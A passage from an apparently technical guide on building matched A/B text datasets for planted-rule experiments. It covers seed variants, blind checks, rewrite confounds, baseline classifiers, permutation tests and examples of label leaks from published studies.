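Two short, negative reviews of boots can have the same length but differ in spelling, grammar, mood and many other properties an experimenter wouldn't think to list. The experimenter can control these without listing them by writing the A text and the B text as two versions of the same review. A model can't use anything the two versions share to predict which label is correct.

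### From one seed to four variants

The work starts from a seed, a short plan for a review such as "boots, short, bought for a hiking trip". For each seed, the experimenter does the following:

1. Fix the topic, sentiment, length and a few details of the story.
2. Write one version that states a price and one that doesn't, then write both again with the opposite sentiment.
3. Mix the four variants with those of other seeds and give them to a different model, or a person, who doesn't know the intended labels. Ask separately whether each text states a price, what it is about and whether it is positive, and have a program count its length.
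4. Keep all four variants if every answer matches the plan. Otherwise discard all four.

Here is one seed after the second step:

| | A (states a price) | B (no price) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | "I bought these boots for a hiking trip. I paid $40 for them. They leaked within a week, and I wouldn't buy them again." | "I bought these boots for a hiking trip. I walked 40 miles in them. They leaked within a week, and I wouldn't buy them again." |
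| Positive | "I bought these boots for a hiking trip. I paid $40 for them. They kept my feet dry, and I would buy them again." | "I bought these boots for a hiking trip. I walked 40 miles in them. They kept my feet dry, and I would buy them again." |

Only the middle sentence differs between A and B, and the filler contains the same number as the price and about as many tokens. The variants still have an off-target change, which is a difference the experimenter didn't intend. Unlike paying $40 for the boots, walking 40 miles in them makes the praise more convincing. Varying the filler from seed to seed, as the previous section recommended, keeps each such effect small.

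The illustrative dataset needs 240 seeds, 20 for each of the 12 combinations of topic and length. Each seed fills one place in four cells, so the 48 cells get 20 reviews each. The experimenter must also keep the variants of a seed together when splitting the data, for reasons the next section explains. In a prompt, it is better to take the A's and B's from different seeds. A model that sees both versions of the boots review can find the rule by comparing two sentences, which makes the task much easier than the experimenter probably intended.

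### Checking the variants without knowing the labels

Asking a model whether two versions are the same apart from the price isn't enough, because it can approve a version whose meaning has changed. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "all streams" for "some streams", and asked four models whether the passage still meant the same. When another model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence, the rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 altered passages without the rewording and 60 of 77 with it. In one case, it approved the passage and described the change from "often" to "always" as minor in its explanation.

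A short checklist of things to compare, including negation, frequency and scope, cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. This supports asking about each attribute separately, as the researchers did in the feature-strength study. But Kaliutau didn't test the checklist on good paraphrases, so it may also make models reject texts that are fine. In the controls, GLM 5.3 Flash used the checklist and rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading, which is weak evidence of this problem.

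The choice of judge also matters. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five models rewrite texts so that the correct label would change, then compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people. The judges that came closest to the human verdicts were from a different model family than the model that rewrote the text and had not been fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuned judges were the most accurate on ordinary texts but often did badly on rewritten ones.

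The share of rewrites counted as successful differed between even the best judge and people by about 23 percentage points on average. Some of that gap is probably due to ambiguity, since the human annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Fairly small models also wrote the rewrites, and it is easier to judge whether a review states a price than whether a half-rewritten film review is still negative. Still, people should check a sample of the variants by hand.

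### Why one failure removes the whole set

Suppose positive reviews with a price tend to sound like advertisements, so 30% of them fail the check, while 10% of each of the other three variants fail (illustrative figures). If the experimenter discards only the failures, 240 seeds leave 168 positive A's and 216 positive B's. The share of A's among positive reviews is then

168 / (168 + 216) ≈ 44%

instead of 50%. The remaining A's and B's also no longer come from the same seeds, so properties that nobody listed can become unbalanced too.

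Discarding whole sets keeps the cells equal but costs more. If the failures are independent, the share of sets that survive is

0.7 × 0.9³ ≈ 51%

and the experimenter needs about 470 seeds to end up with 240 sets. Rewriting only the failed variant would be cheaper, but that variant would then have gone through more editing than the others.

Rejecting whole sets doesn't help if the judge is biased. A judge that recognises prices by their dollar signs would reject every set with "forty euros" in an A or "a $200 carpet" in a B. The surviving reviews would then have a dollar sign in every A and in no B, which is the proxy the experimenter was trying to remove. Reading twenty or thirty rejected sets should be enough to notice this.

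### Templates, rewriting and writing from scratch

There are three common ways to produce the variants:

| Method | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a sentence into a template | Every word outside the slot | How well the sentence fits the text around it |
| Rewriting by a language model | The story and most of the content | Spelling, length, formatting and tone |
| Writing each version from scratch | Only what the plan specifies | Everything else |

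Matched texts made from templates are the easiest to check. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a strict version of this check for edits to requests. A verifier model accepts an edit only if it replaces a single value and leaves the rest alone, so changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" fails. The replacement's length must also stay within set limits. The main weakness of templates is repetition. If all 480 A's use one of ten price sentences, a model can learn those sentences instead of what they have in common.

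A language model can fit the price into the text more naturally, but it may change too little or too much. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that models asked to change a text's label often make only superficial edits, or add a negation that leaves the label unchanged. A model told to remove the price from a review might similarly write "I won't say what I paid". The result is a valid B, but if many B's contain such a phrase and no A does, the phrase predicts the label.

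Texts written from scratch sound the most natural but leak the most information about their labels. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), GPT-4 wrote examples for the three-label sentence-pair task from the first section. Two classifiers that were trained on human-written examples and saw only the second sentence labeled about 82% and 88% of GPT-4's examples correctly, compared with 64% and 72% of new human-written examples. GPT-4's examples evidently contained the same patterns as the human-written ones, and more consistently.

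Templates with a large stock of different sentences are probably the best choice for an attribute that fits into one sentence, such as a price. Flattery or dishonesty can run through a whole text, so a template may have no slot for it. The experimenter then has to rewrite the text and measure what else the rewriting changes.

### Traces of editing

If a language model edits only one version of each text, any trace of the editing also reveals the label. This would happen with the quickest way to get a matched dataset, which is to take 480 real reviews that state a price and have a language model remove the price from a copy of each.

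Such traces are easy to find. *MixDetect* (2026) locates the words that an AI system has edited from the finished text alone. Its score rises with more AI editing but hardly changes when one person edits another's writing. Language models also represent this difference internally. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a probe's score was higher the more heavily an AI system had edited a human text. This suggests that the information is available to a model, though it doesn't prove that the model would use it to label reviews.

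Let a be the share of A's that a language model has edited and b the share of B's. Suppose the model in the experiment recognises a fraction h of edited texts and mistakes a fraction f of unedited ones for edited. The rule "edited means B" then has an accuracy of

½ + ½ (b − a)(h − f)

If only the B's are edited, and h is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the rule is right 90% of the time. The experimenter can't do much about h and f, but can easily make a equal to b, which makes the accuracy 50% however visible the editing is. So the A's and B's should go through the same pipeline, with the same model, instructions, settings and number of passes.

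Using the same model matters because models have recognisable styles. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier that used only words and short phrases was 98.7% accurate at identifying which of seven models had written a passage. Rewriting the passages removed much of the evidence about which model had written them, but left the evidence that separated them from human texts. Some of that remaining evidence may concern content, because the human texts matched the passages only in register. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, classifiers could tell models apart about as well after paraphrasing or translation. Since the two studies disagree, it would be unwise to rely on paraphrasing to hide the difference if one model writes the A's and another writes the B's.

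Gardner and colleagues suggest using different editing processes for the training and test data. An editing habit that predicts the label in training is then less likely to help a model on the test data. Within each set, texts with either label should still go through the same editing process.

Even a shared pipeline can edit the texts for the two labels differently. If all the seeds are reviews with a price, the model has to delete something to make a B but not to make an A, and deletions may leave abrupt transitions. Starting from a text with neither a price nor a filler avoids this, because the model then adds a sentence in both cases.

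### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in measuring how reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, respond to attributes such as sentiment or length. When a language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, it changes other things too, so a difference in score may not be due to that attribute. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the researchers had asked it to change. In one case, a request to make an answer more positive turned "I'm not sure I understand this" into a cheerful explanation of the service the user had asked about.

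Their solution is to rewrite each text twice, changing the attribute and then changing it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, w) be y after a rewrite that gives the attribute the value w, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For an original that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

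For an original without it, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The overall estimate is the average of δ over all the texts.

This works under two assumptions. One is that the off-target features of a rewritten text, which Reber and colleagues call ξ, follow the same distribution whether the rewrite added the attribute or removed it. The other is that these features contribute separately to the score. If z stands for everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, the score is then g(w, z) + h(ξ), and the average of δ for a given text is

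g(1, z) + E[h(ξ)] − g(0, z) − E[h(ξ)] = g(1, z) − g(0, z)

The errors don't have to be small, only the same on average in both directions.

To show what happens with a single rewrite, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews had a score of −7.6 with its typos. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, correcting the typos along the way, and the score rose to −5.6. After a second rewrite, which restored the vowel but not the typos, it was still −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs a review two points:

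−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer:

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite method's error grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The bias isn't always that large. When Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, both methods gave results near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted as length and sentiment became more strongly correlated. Rewriting twice also doesn't help when the attribute doesn't suit the text. When GPT-4o was asked to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse that sentiment, it produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

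### What carries over to building a dataset

RATE estimates effects on reward models, and Reber and colleagues didn't use it to build datasets. Leaving out the originals also works for datasets, since all the remaining texts then have the rewriter's spelling and formatting. The cancellation of errors works less well, because it can make an average right while individual texts still contain large errors. A language model learns from individual texts and can use any error that is more common with one label.

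The number of rewrites can be a confound. If every seed is a real review with a price, every B is rewritten once and every A twice. RATE's first assumption implies that the second rewrite doesn't change the off-target features any further. That is plausible for typos, since the first rewrite leaves none to correct, but not for length if each rewrite shortens the text by 5%. Using seeds with a price for half of the pairs and seeds without one for the other half gives each label equal numbers of texts rewritten once and twice.

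### Measuring off-target changes

Instructions to change nothing else aren't reliable. Kaliutau's rewriter was told to keep every other claim, but a review of 24 of its rewrites found possible further changes of meaning in 20. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, measured less obvious changes when they used GPT-4 Turbo to correct, complicate or simplify student essays. For each property they calculated Cohen's d, which is the same as the previous section's standardised difference when the groups are equally large. These are the values for six of their seven measures on one set of essays:

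| Property | Correcting errors | Making the language more complex | Simplifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −0.10 | 0.08 | −1.06 |
| Average sentence length | −0.25 | 0.45 | −1.71 |
| Depth of sentence structure | −0.07 | 0.98 | −1.54 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.09 | 2.99 | −0.61 |
| Rarity of vocabulary | −1.51 | 5.28 | −0.91 |
| Density of errors | −5.12 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

When prompted to simplify essays while keeping their original length, GPT-4 Turbo shortened them by about one standard deviation. If lengths follow a bell curve, the best length cutoff would distinguish the originals from the simplified versions about 70% of the time. Correcting errors was supposed to keep the same words, but the vocabulary became much less rare, perhaps partly because misspelt words count as very rare ones.

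Wang, Hu and Zhao also compared the texts by embedding similarity, a common automatic measure of whether two texts have the same meaning. The corrected essays had an average similarity of 0.94 to the originals, out of a maximum of 1, even though their error density had fallen by five standard deviations. A high similarity therefore does not rule out that editing has left traces in the text.

For a planted-rule dataset, the experimenter should compare the finished A's with the finished B's. If the rewriter removes every typo from both, d for errors is huge between the texts before and after rewriting but zero between the labels, so errors don't leak the label. The experimenter should also count how often the A is longer than the B from the same seed. If the A is one token longer in nearly every pair, d for length barely changes, because reviews vary so much in length, but the count shows that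 the rewriter treats the labels differently.

### Automatic checks on each rewrite

Averages don't identify the individual rewrites that went wrong. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, screen each one with a program. They combine the scores of several judge models and want to reduce the influence of formatting, length and style, so their rewrites change a nuisance variable and should leave the quality of the text alone. A rewrite by a language model has to keep every number and the same count of negations, and must not add web links. It also has to share enough content words with the original and stay within a range of lengths. For word overlap they use the Jaccard similarity:

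J = words in both texts / words in either text

The limits depend on the rewrite's purpose. A rewrite that makes a text more concise must have J ≥ 0.55 and be 55% to 92% of the original length. One that turns lists and headings into ordinary prose must have J ≥ 0.75 and be 85% to 120% of the original length.

These checks can be too strict for long texts. When Shin and Sala used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite research papers, the rewrites failed the number check, so they used simple formatting changes instead. The checks can also be too lenient. In one of their examples, the writer of a restaurant review "really" likes the place and loves the patio. In the concise version, the writer only likes the place and calls the patio "nice". This version passed every check, although the prompt had asked for the same sentiment. Shin and Sala acknowledge that the checks don't guarantee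 that a rewrite preserves what it should.

Most of the checks also work for the boots review. All four variants contain the same numbers because the filler reuses the number 40. The number of negations should match between the A and B versions with the same sentiment, but not between the positive and negative versions. With a template, the program can simply require every word outside the slot to be identical.

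### When edits remove a word's link to the label

Editing can also correct biased wording that was already in the raw reviews. To work out when it does, Gardner and colleagues imagine an editor who takes texts from a biased dataset, makes small changes and relabels the results. For each word, the edit sensitivity s is the probability that the label changes, given that the word occurs in the edited text. If words, edits and label changes are all independent, the edited texts are free of bias for that word only if there was no bias to begin with, if every edit adds the word where it was missing and removes it where it was present, or if s = ½, which is the only practical option.

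A small calculation shows why. Suppose 62% of the raw reviews with "worth" are A's, and the edits leave the word in place. The share of A's among the edited reviews with "worth" is then

0.62 × (1 − s) + 0.38 × s

This is 62% if the label never changes, 50% if it changes half the time, and 38% if it always changes, so changing every label reverses the bias without reducing it.

Gardner and colleagues looked for this pattern in two hand-edited datasets. In BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost none of the words that had been linked to one answer still were after editing. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the sentiment, so the sensitivity was 1 for every word. The edited reviews were about as biased as the originals.

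The result concerns the edited texts alone. If the experimenter keeps both versions of each review, changing the label every time is exactly right, because "worth" then occurs once with A and once with B for every seed:

(62% + 38%) / 2 = 50%

The matched sets remove the bias and also fit the rule of thumb that half of the edits should change the label, since switching the price changes it and switching the sentiment doesn't.

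Gardner and colleagues consider their independence assumptions unrealistic for human edits and treat the result as a guideline. A planted-rule dataset violates these assumptions by design, because adding "I paid $40" changes a word and the label together. Editing can't balance "paid" that way, so the experimenter still needs some B's that contain the word, as in the previous section.

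## Checking for leaks with simple classifiers

A classifier trained on the finished reviews should label them all correctly because the price decides every label, so a score of 100% is not evidence of a leak. To check whether anything else reveals the label, the experimenter has to hide the price and test whether a simple classifier still does better than chance. A baseline classifier is one that works from limited information like this.

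### Hiding the price

In the boots review, the experimenter replaces all of "I paid $40 for them" with the word HIDDEN. Replacing only "$40" would leave "I paid HIDDEN for them", which still gives the label away. The experimenter also replaces the B version's filler, "I walked 40 miles in them", with HIDDEN, because the word would reveal the label if it appeared only in the A versions.

When the reviews come from a template, the A and B versions are now identical. Any classifier must give both the same label and get exactly one of them right, so its accuracy is 50%. The test then catches only programming mistakes. It is much more useful for reviews that a language model rewrote or wrote from scratch, because the text around the price may differ too.

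Hiding too little can cause a false alarm. In the earlier example of breaking up proxies, 300 A's and 180 B's contained a dollar sign. Suppose the experimenter hides the prices in the A's but leaves sentences such as "Ruined a $200 carpet" visible in the B's. The rule "a dollar sign means B, no dollar sign means A" is then right for

(180 + 480) / 960 ≈ 69%

of the masked reviews, although in the original reviews a dollar sign points towards A. To avoid this, the experimenter should treat the carpet sentence as the filler and hide it.

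Programs that search for prices also make mistakes. One that looks for dollar signs misses "forty euros", and one that looks for numbers also hides the model number of a pair of headphones. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), a study of peer reviews, withdrew seven findings, one of them because a search pattern for numerals had matched the names of models instead of results. The study now prints each search pattern's twenty most frequent matches in context before using it, which would also be a quick check on a price mask.

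Masking the attribute also hides any leak in the fillers. If every filler were about distance, a masked test couldn't reveal it, so the experimenter has to count the kinds of filler separately. Masking an attribute that runs through a whole text, such as flattery, may leave nothing to test. In that case, the experimenter can still use the baselines that don't use the text, then train a classifier on the unmasked texts and judge whether its most predictive words express flattery.

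### Six baselines, from the simplest up

| Baseline | What a score above chance means | What a score at chance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | One label is more common | Everything else |
| Length alone | The labels differ in length | Length combined with other properties |
| Topic and sentiment alone | Some cells hold more of one label | Properties nobody recorded |
| Small decision tree on all nuisance variables | Some combination of recorded properties reveals the label | Properties nobody recorded |
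| Bag of words on masked text | The wording around the price differs | Word order, and anything the mask hides |
| Classifier on embeddings of masked text | Something about the text differs, though it may be hard to name | Faint leaks, and anything the mask hides |

The majority baseline always predicts the label that was more common in training. It should score 50% here, but it can score 0% if the experimenter trains on 959 reviews and tests on the one left over. Leaving out a review labeled A makes B the majority label, and vice versa, so the prediction is always wrong. Keeping the labels equally common in each training and test set prevents this.

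The length baseline should use the token count of the full review and allow several cutoffs, because a label can be more common at medium lengths. The topic and sentiment baselines should use the values from the blind check of the finished reviews. All other recorded details are also worth adding, such as the writer, the date, the model that edited the text and the review's position in the file.

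A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a review has over 50 words and then whether it is negative, so it can find variables that are informative only in combination. But many tree-building programs choose each test by how much it helps on its own, and stop when no single test helps. To find such combinations, the experimenter should make the program add three or four tests in sequence even when none helps on its own.

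A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and predicts the label from the total. This lets it combine imbalances too small for the single-word z test to detect. A majority vote of twenty-five unrelated properties that each agree with the label 55% of the time would give the right label about 69% of the time.

An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. A classifier trained on embeddings can detect tone, formality and other properties that don't depend on particular words.

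The length baseline is worth running before a classifier on the embeddings because it is the most likely to find a leak through length. With only 960 reviews, a classifier with many inputs can miss a leak that a simpler one would find. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) simulated two sets of a few hundred items and kept the underlying difference between them the same while increasing the number of features. The classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2% with 96 features to 60.9% with 400 and 57.0% with 1,200.

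### Cross-validation, AUC and chance

A classifier can memorise the reviews it was trained on, so it should be judged only on other reviews. In five-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the 960 reviews into five parts of 192, trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. This gives every review a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.

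Besides accuracy, the experimenter should report the AUC (called AUROC in an earlier section), which is the probability that a random A gets a higher score than a random B. If three A's score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two B's score 0.5 and 0.3, the A has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it can reveal a leak that accuracy misses. For example, if a classifier gave every A a score of 0.9 and every B a score of 0.8, a cutoff of 0.5 would label them all A and the accuracy would be 50%, but the AUC would be 1.

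Even without a leak, accuracy will rarely be exactly 50%. Its standard error at chance, which is the typical size of the random error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

for n independent reviews. That is 1.6 percentage points for 960 reviews and 3.6 for a single test set of 192. A baseline that scores 55% is therefore about three standard errors above chance in the first case but only 1.4 in the second, which could easily be luck. This is a good reason to use all five parts.

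The four variants of one seed aren't independent, though. If ρ is the correlation between the classifier's successes on variants of the same seed, the standard error becomes

√(0.25 × (1 + 3ρ) / 960)

If the classifier always gets all four variants right or all four wrong, ρ is 1, the dataset gives the same precision as 240 independent reviews, and the standard error doubles to 3.2 points. Dependence can also reduce the standard error. When the masked A and B are identical, the classifier gets exactly two of the four variants right, so ρ is −1/3 and the standard error is zero.

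### Keeping the variants of a review together

All four variants of a seed must be in the same cross-validation fold, because separating them can distort the measured accuracy. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to recognise when a text contradicts a language model's stored knowledge. The data came in pairs, one version with a contradiction and one without. When Yen assigned the versions to training and test sets at random, the probe at one layer was right only 24.4% of the time, far below chance, compared with 56% when each pair stayed together.

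The random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The test version was then nearly a copy of a training example with the opposite label, so the probe tended to mislabel it. In the extreme case of the masked boots reviews, a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training review would be wrong whenever the other version was in the training set.

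A dataset can have a leak even if the score is below 50%, because the leak may raise the score while the near-copies lower it. A score far below chance is a reason to check the split. For the reviews, dividing the 240 seeds into five groups of 48 solves the problem and still gives 192 reviews per part.

Each text's assignment to the training or test set should also stay the same when the dataset grows. A random shuffle can move texts between the sets whenever someone adds new ones. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, instead calculate the assignment from an identifier shared by related texts, such as the question that several answers respond to.

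### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how well a baseline would do by luck, without assuming that the reviews are independent. It works like this:

1. Run the full cross-validation and record the accuracy.
2. For each seed, toss a coin and either swap the A and B labels of its variants or leave them alone.
3. Train the classifier again on the shuffled labels, with the same five parts, and record the new accuracy.
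4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 11 of 999 shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, p is 12/1000 = 0.012.

Step 3 takes the most computing time. Keeping the trained classifier and resampling only the test reviews would be faster, but it ignores chance variation in training. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, resampling the items with a fixed classifier gave a significant result at the 5% level in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% when shuffling the labels and refitting.

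Refitting the classifier for each shuffle can be fast. Braun used ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are a matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix depends only on the texts and how they are divided, so it can be computed once, and each shuffle then takes one multiplication. With 1,000 items in each set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after a few seconds of preparation, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for refitting from scratch.

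Comparing two baselines adds another source of error. Braun wanted to detect whether a language model had seen certain test questions during training, so he trained probes to separate suspect questions from similar ones that the model had probably not seen. The two sets also differed as texts, so Braun subtracted an estimate of how well a probe could separate them from those differences alone. When Braun treated that estimate as exact, one result looked clearly significant (p = 0.0075). But the estimate depended on random choices, and when Braun repeated it with different ones, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the results of the permutation test did. Accounting for this variation raised p to 0.0745, so the paper's only significant result was no longer significant.

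Suppose a bag-of-words classifier scores 55% on the reviews and a classifier using only length scores 51%, each with a standard error of 1.6 points (illustrative figures). The 4-point difference is 2.5 standard errors if the length score is treated as exact. If both scores vary independently, the difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points and is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. Because both classifiers use the same reviews, their errors are probably related, so the best approach is to run both on every shuffle and record the difference.

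### A leak spread through the whole text

A few simple baselines can reveal a lot about a popular collection of real and fake news on which researchers often report 99% accuracy. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined where such scores come from. All 21,417 real articles came from Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a classifier could do well by recognising the publisher.

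Verma's simplest baseline used only each article's subject field, such as "worldnews". It classified every article correctly because the real and fake articles shared no subject values. Verma then removed that field, the agency's name and duplicate articles. A classifier that used only words and word pairs still had an F1 score of 0.981. F1 combines the share of articles flagged as fake that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

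Deleting the most telling words hardly helped, as F1 was still 0.960 without the top 100 words and 0.926 without the top 1,000. The agency's house style showed in words such as "said" and weekday names, while the other outlets often used "video" and "featured image". Too many small differences like these remained for deletion to work. To test whether the classifiers had learned anything about truth, Verma tried them on 1,267 short political statements from another dataset, where the AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57. The change from long articles to short statements may explain some of that drop.

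If all the A's came from one shopping site and all the B's from another, removing "refund" and "worth" would be just as useless. The experimenter would need A's and B's from both sites.

Two other checks in the audit take little enough work to run on any dataset. Verma found that 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Duplicates with the same label make a score too high, unlike the opposite-label versions in Yen's pairs. Verma also ran the whole procedure once with shuffled labels and got an AUC of 0.497, so a programming error probably didn't leak the labels.

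A language model may exploit a leak better than a simple classifier can. DistilBERT, a small language model that Verma fine-tuned on the same articles, had an F1 of 0.999 on ordinary test articles, compared with 0.991 for the best simple classifier. But when the test articles covered different subjects, DistilBERT lost more than twice as much of its ability to rank fake articles above real ones as the simple classifier did. So if a bag of words can label 60% of the reviews correctly, a language model might be able to label more of them using the same leak.

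### Leaks from how the texts were collected

Spangher and colleagues looked for leaks in a much larger collection, CreativePreferences, which contains 2.8 million texts, from jokes to patents, with records of which ones people preferred. They wanted to know how much of these preferences people can put into words, so they had to rule out predictions based on irrelevant properties. Each task has a list of known nuisance variables, such as length, date, venue and mix of genres. For academic papers, they controlled for 43 to 57 variables per label, including topic, venue and year.

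Even with lists like these, some of the worst leaks came from the way the researchers had collected the texts:

| Texts | What differed between the labels | Score before and after repair (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Very short stories | Live web pages or archived copies | 0.90 → 0.50 |
| Cartoon captions | Curly or straight quotation marks | 0.996 → 0.73 |
| Television sketches | Transcripts by fans or by software | 0.73 → 0.55 |
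| Posts on humour forums | Posts from eleven months or from a few days | 0.81 → 0.76 |

These scores come from different baselines, so they don't show which leak was worst. After the researchers repaired the short-story dataset by downloading all the stories from the same archive, a word-based classifier's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.54. They also rebuilt the forum datasets and replaced the earlier figures, which had been 0.02 to 0.03 too high for their main model.

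The researchers had to repair the captions more than once. Magazine editors had chosen some captions as finalists, and the rest were ordinary entries. After standardising the quotation marks, the researchers found 24 punctuation marks and other symbols that appeared in ordinary entries but never in finalists. Finalists were also more likely to end with a full stop (85% against 69%), probably because editors had tidied them. A bag-of-words classifier that discards punctuation would miss these differences, but a language model can detect them. For the reviews, the experimenter should add a baseline that uses short sequences of characters, including spaces and punctuation.

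Another useful precaution is to test the tests. Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of the preferred jokes and 15% of the others. A rule based on the mark alone is right

(55% + 85%) / 2 = 70%

of the time if the two groups are equally large. Several of their checks found the mark, but one that scrambled the words did not, because scrambling moved the mark away from the end of the joke. The experimenter can plant a similar mark in a copy of the reviews. If the baselines miss it, their failure to find anything in the real dataset means little.

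Statistical tests also can't determine which properties should count as nuisance variables. Of the 68 properties of the jokes that the researchers treated as irrelevant, tests alone flagged only 6, and the researchers relied on a language model's judgement for the others.

### Leaks that no partial baseline can find

All of these baselines work from part of the information, and a leak can depend on the parts together. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show this. They used pairs of sentences with three possible labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then added one code word to each sentence and chose the code words so that the combination gave away the label:

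| | Second sentence has word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence has word 1 | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| Word 2 | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| Word 3 | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so one code word alone doesn't predict the label, just as length or sentiment alone didn't in the earlier example. A model that uses both words can score 100% without using the meaning of either sentence.

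Feng and colleagues also looked for such leaks in SNLI, the large dataset of sentence pairs that Gardner and colleagues tested word by word. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, which cut the errors by about 15%. "The young boy is crying" usually contradicted a first sentence that ended in "camera", because people in those sentences tended to smile at cameras. A camera may be weak but genuine evidence of a smile, but the intended task doesn't call for such evidence. A baseline that used only the second sentence couldn't have found this leak.

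Masking separates the hidden statement from the rest of the review, so a masked baseline can't detect a mismatch between the two. Suppose a faulty template puts "I walked 40 miles in them" into a review of a kettle. The sentence and the rest of the review each look normal alone, but the sentence is out of place in the full text. If this happens only in reviews labeled B, a model can label a review B whenever a sentence doesn't fit. To check for this leak, the experimenter could ask people who don't know the rule to read full reviews and mark any sentence that seems out of place, then count the marks for each label.

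When a simple classifier fails to predict the labels, that is evidence only against the kinds of leak it could have detected. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use.

### Leaks that models ignore

Conversely, a property may strongly predict the label without a model using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this with two fairly old language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on another dataset of sentence pairs. They had a language model propose surface patterns and write each as a short program, then kept ten that reliably predicted a label.

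To test whether the classifiers relied on a pattern, the researchers had GPT-4o remove it from a text without changing the correct label. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked that the label still applied. The researchers concluded that a classifier relied on the pattern if its probability for the associated label fell significantly and by more than 3 percentage points. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

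The pattern that both ignored, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was one of the stronger predictors. Its odds ratio was 10.01, so the odds of the associated label were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it. (In the raw reviews, the odds of an A are 19 to 1 for long reviews and 1 to 19 for short ones, so length has an odds ratio of 361.) Both may have ignored the pattern because it was too rare to be worth learning.

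Ravuru and Srivastava also tried two collections of film reviews, where the patterns were mostly words that express sentiment. BERT relied on none of the five patterns they could test in one collection and none of the eight in the other. They had expected this, because sentiment words are what the task is about. But the test could hardly have had another result, because an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive will probably add a word like "excellent", and a classifier that relies entirely on positive words would still give the same answer. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on particular words, but not whether it used sentiment words as a group.

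The edits for the other patterns sometimes removed several at once, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single pattern. Also, the method can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes most differences of tone or style.

A leak that one model doesn't use may still affect another. RoBERTa didn't use three patterns that BERT used, and the next model might use all ten. If the dataset isn't finished, repairing a leak is usually easier than showing that no model will use it. If the experiment is already over, the experimenter can test whether the model in that experiment used the leak. The next section explains how.

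### What to do about a leak

Suppose a bag-of-words classifier scores 61% on the masked reviews. The experimenter should first check that the mask hid every price and that the variants of each seed stayed together. If both are true, the next step is to read the words with the largest weights and the reviews that the classifier labelled most confidently. A decision tree's splits identify the leak directly. Embeddings are harder to interpret, but comparing the reviews that the classifier most confidently labelled A with those it most confidently labelled B often reveals the difference.

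A high AUC from a ready-made classifier shows that the two labels differ in something the classifier responds to, which may not be the property it was trained to recognise. If a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews separates the A's from the B's, the leak may still be something other than sentiment. When Yen applied probes to a new set of 170 short statements, even randomly chosen directions in the model's internal activity had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91.

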